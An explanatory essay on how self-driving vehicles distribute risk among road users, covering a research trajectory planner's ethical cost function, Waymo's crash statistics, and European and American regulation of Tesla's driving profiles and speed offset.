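Regional differences in how vehicles drive are easiest to defend when they respond to local conditions, such as snow, deer, single-track lanes, laws and customs. Pedestrians in Britain may cross most roads wherever they like, whereas in Germany crossing on a red light is an offence, so a vehicle should be designed for different pedestrian behaviour in each country. Britain's draft principle on local conditions follows this logic. Governments also have good reasons to decide locally where vehicles may operate, because a system that works on a grid of wide streets may fail in a medieval town centre.

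It is harder to name a fact about a place that would make an old person's life count for less there. The EU has accordingly adopted a common ban on weighing personal characteristics, while leaving traffic rules and operation under local control. The separation is not complete, because the EU regulation defines unreasonable risk partly by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar situations. On that definition alone, a more dangerous vehicle could pass in a country where people drive badly.

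How vehicles should treat the number of people at risk is the main question that nobody has harmonised. The north and the south could each try to legislate on it, but they would be regulating the design of a certified vehicle and might lose in court. A region that wants to protect bystanders can more simply set a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. It can do this today, and every self-driving vehicle that enters has to obey the limit. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is still going at about 32 when it reaches her. At 30, it stops with about 4 metres to spare.

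## How vehicles in use distribute risk

A speed limit controls a vehicle's behaviour from outside, but within that limit the vehicle's software still calculates, many times a second, how much room to leave beside a cyclist and when to brake.

Planning software published by researchers generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates how likely the vehicle is to hit someone and how bad the collision would be. The vehicle then follows the path with the best score. This scoring influences who is exposed to danger, even though the program needs no list of whom to save.

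### Half a metre

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a person. Harm is measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest). Suppose a self-driving car with one occupant passes between a cyclist on its right and an oncoming lorry on its left. If the car hit the cyclist, the cyclist's harm would be 0.5. If it hit the lorry, the occupant's harm would be 0.6, and the lorry driver is barely at risk. The figures below are made up and are per million such passes.

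| | Near the cyclist | Half a metre closer to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 6 | 4 |
| Cyclist's risk | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 1 | 4 |
| Occupant's risk | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Total risk | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Moving the car half a metre towards the lorry cuts the cyclist's risk by a third and quadruples the occupant's. A program that minimises total risk therefore keeps the car near the cyclist, while one designed to expose both people to the same risk moves it towards the lorry.

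### A planner that combines five principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source research planner that works this way. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, and the planner uses this to calculate the chance of hitting each of them on each path the vehicle could take. A formula fitted to American crash records then estimates the harm using the masses, speeds, angle and point of impact, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. Mass matters a great deal because a 1.5-tonne car that hits a 15-tonne lorry changes speed ten times as much as the lorry does.

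The planner does not use age, sex or other personal characteristics, which fits the German ban. It also does not take helmets into account, so it would treat Goodall's two motorcyclists alike. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, and based the harm figure on the chance of at least a serious injury. As a result, the planner cannot distinguish between two collisions that are equally likely to injure someone seriously, even if one is much more likely to kill.

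The planner combines five principles:

- No path may exceed a maximum acceptable risk if a path below that ceiling is available.
- The average risk to all road users should be low.
- The differences between people's risks should be small.
- The greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
- The risk of people who are responsible for the danger counts for less. They may have broken a traffic rule, be driving something heavy and fast, or have had more room to avoid the collision.

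In the example, a ceiling of 2.5 in a million rules out the path near the cyclist. A ceiling of 1.5 in a million rules out both paths, so the car waits behind the cyclist until the lorry has passed.

The other four principles make up a cost function, and the planner picks the path with the lowest cost:

cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − *w*₁ × discount for responsibility

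The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each principle counts, and the exponent γ reduces the influence of very unlikely harms. In normal driving, the planner also penalizes lost time and discomfort. If no acceptable path is left, it considers only risk.

If *w*₁ is 1, the path near the cyclist scores 1.8 + 2.4*w*₂ and the path near the lorry scores 2.2 + 0.4*w*₂. The car takes the path with the lower score, so it moves towards the lorry if *w*₂ is above 0.2. The greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, because the car could hit the lorry on either, so that term doesn't affect the choice between them. Slowing down would reduce that harm.

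If the cyclist is breaking a traffic rule and the program counts only half of the cyclist's risk in the average, the car moves over only if *w*₂ is above 0.325. At 0.25, the car would give extra room to a law-abiding cyclist but not to this one. Some people would call that fair, and others would say riding without a light is no reason to pass someone more closely.

Geisslinger and colleagues give the discount the same weight as average risk so that endangering a responsible person for no benefit never lowers the planner's cost. But the printed formula averages the risks and sums the discounts. With two people, if the discount is above half, endangering the responsible person lowers the cost. The example avoids this by averaging the discount too.

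### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most risks were close to zero under all three planners.

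Taking risk into account lowered it for everyone. The ethical planner posed about the same risk to the vehicle's occupants as the selfish planner, but significantly less to people outside, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than other road users because collisions hurt them more.

The simulated crashes are weaker evidence. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm in them under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. The results therefore support the claim that a planner can protect people outside the vehicle with little added risk to its occupants, but they do not show what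 happens when the planner discounts the risk of rule-breakers.

### Who sets the weights

The simulations gave every principle the same weight, which is not a neutral choice. Suppose another path raised the occupant's risk from 0.6 to 2.0 and left the cyclist's at 3.0. The two risks would be closer together, but nobody would be safer. With equal weights, the average risk and the difference in risk add up to 4.2 on the original path and 3.5 on the new one, so the car would choose the new path. Philosophers call the objection that equality can favor harming some people without helping anyone the levelling-down objection. It applies to this formula whenever *w*₂ is more than half of *w*₁.

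The principles are also on different scales. In the example, the greatest harm is 0.6 and the average risk is 1.8 in a million, so without the exponent the term for the worst off would be more than 300,000 times as large as the term for average risk. Setting the size of γ is therefore a moral choice as well as a technical one.

The disagreement about bystanders also arises here. Suppose a car must hit either three pedestrians in its lane or one person on the pavement, and the harm to each person hit would be 0.9. Total risk is 2.7 if the car stays in its lane and 0.9 if it swerves. Only a discount for pedestrians responsible for the danger could favour staying, and it would have to cut the three pedestrians' risk by more than two thirds. Without such a discount, or a separate rule keeping the car off the pavement, the planner would steer into the person there, which the German commission's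 ban on offsetting victims forbids.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the ceiling open. They suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones, and call user choice an important requirement. But they also want the values to come from a social consensus among all road users. These proposals conflict, because a car owner cannot choose a different figure alone if all road users must agree on how much extra risk a cyclist may bear.

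People may find it even harder to agree on weights than on principles, since hardly anyone has an opinion on whether *w*₂ should be 0.2 or 0.3. A regulator could instead show people how a car drives under each setting, much as Krügel and Uhl asked participants to position a car between two others. The regulator could then set a minimum passing distance or a maximum level of risk and leave the formula to the manufacturer.

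### What Waymo's crash record shows

This planner is a research program, and companies' software may work differently. Crash records show how commercial vehicles perform. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the table are calculated from the company's crash rates.

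| Crashes with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

Waymo does not seem to have achieved its overall reduction by shifting risk to people outside its cars. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists make up about 13% of its injury crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers. On these figures, its cars would meet the EU expert group's requirement not to increase any group's risk, at least for these three groups.

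The improvement varies much more by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include every crash regardless of fault, so they do not show how often the Waymo car was hit from behind.

The company did this analysis itself, but used published methods and crash reports that federal rules require. The most important assumption is that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. Without an adjustment for those unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

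The comparison is narrower than the headline suggests because it leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. Outside analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also does not yet report a separate rate for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

The choice of benchmark would matter more to a British regulator. Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, not just careful and competent ones. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, sober driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

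Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Its system needs a human supervisor, so it does not count as a self-driving vehicle here, and Tesla acknowledges on its *Article 39* dashboard that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving is. If people switch the system on mainly in easy conditions, it will look safer than it is. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that independent researchers called the safety figures Tesla gave the Dutch vehicle authority misleading marketing. Two days later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that the authority denied Tesla had misled it.

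### What crash records leave out

Even Waymo's records contain little information about how its software allocates harm. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. A crash that slightly injures one person therefore counts the same as one that slightly injures five, although harm minimisation depends on how many people are hurt.

The categories don't show who was hurt either. In collisions with other cars, one fleet might protect its own passengers while the people in the other car get hurt, and a second fleet might do the opposite. If each had seven such crashes at intersections, both would report seven intersection crashes with injuries.

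Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data omit human drivers whose vehicles were not touched. If a Waymo car brakes sharply and two vehicles behind it collide with each other, the comparison does not include that crash. Other harms do not appear in crash reports. The Verge Today (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A vehicle that stops whenever a situation is uncertain may protect everyone near it but delay help for someone farther away.

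Robotaxis often drive empty between customers, and an empty car can hit a wall to save a pedestrian and damage only property. Waymo's records would show more about how risk is distributed if they separated empty trips from occupied ones and listed who was hurt inside and outside the car.

### Looking for a real dilemma

The Franschhoek bus crash is a documented example of a dilemma situation with a human driver. To establish that a self-driving vehicle had faced one, an investigator would need to know what else the vehicle could have done. A record of speed and position shows only the path it took, so the operator would also have to keep a record of the paths it rejected and the estimated risk to each person on them.

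Without that evidence, other failures can be mistaken for dilemmas. In 2018 a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the official investigation, as summarised in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 110 metres in six seconds and can stop in about 30 metres. The vehicle needed to recognise that something was in the way and brake, rather than choose between victims.

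Waymo's record is also too short to settle how common dilemmas are. If the Freewheeling blog's guess of one trolley case per 12 billion miles is right, the chance of at least one in Waymo's 271.3 million miles is about 2%. If such cases are a hundred times as common, the fleet should have met two or three. A complete search that found none would therefore be weak evidence that they never happen. Waymo says its cars regularly encounter vehicles that run red lights and pedestrians who appear suddenly from behind parked cars. Either could develop into a dilemma, so their frequency is a good reason to study near misses as well as crashes.

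### Driving modes that owners can choose

The closest thing to a personal setting on today's roads is a choice of driving style. In the United States, Tesla's supervised system lets drivers choose between Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max profiles, which affect speed, overtaking and lane changes. Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

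A faster profile saves the occupants time and exposes people outside the car to more danger, so it does part of what an ethical knob would do, even though no profile lets owners choose whom the car should protect in a crash. Owners also have less control than a knob would give them. 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) reports that the profiles replaced a maximum speed that owners could set themselves, and that their behaviour changes with software updates. Some owners find Standard too fast, and others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. An owner may therefore choose a profile without knowing how much risk it creates, though the driver still has to pay any speeding fine.

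American regulators have mostly responded by investigating and by placing responsibility on the driver. In 2022, Tesla recalled more than 50,000 vehicles to disable a feature that let them roll through intersections without stopping, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million vehicles with Tesla's system, citing 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency then asked Tesla about Mad Max mode and said that the driver was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

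European regulators have gone further and changed the setting. Tesla does not offer the five profiles in Europe. Instead, it offered a "speed offset", which let drivers set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50%, and a function that adapts the car's speed to surrounding traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026, and other countries recognised its approval. Claims Journal (2026) reported that an Estonian transport official called speeding a concern but said Estonia had approved the system because the driver remains responsible.

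Critics thought this was not enough. A Belgian road-safety group found that the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, 2026). The European Transport Safety Council argued that the offset itself was unlawful (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

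Germany said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla renamed the system and limited the offset to 10%. In November RDW approved both changes at Tesla's request. The offset now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The European Commission has confirmed that it wants further safety changes first, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

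The lower cap matters to the child in the earlier example, who steps out 10 metres ahead of a car in a 30 km/h zone. A car travelling at the limit stops about 4 metres short of her, and one with a 10% offset stops about 3 metres short. A car with a 50% offset hits her at about 22 km/h. Regulators have in effect capped a personal setting that puts other people at risk, although the cap still lets drivers exceed the legal limit.

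Holding the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it does not protect children, and it cannot work when there is no driver. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that in October 2026 the American agency NHTSA was reviewing a petition which claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The allegation covers about 1,000 vehicles. Tesla is also training its software to match the preferences of the people in the car, and pedestrians have no way to add theirs.
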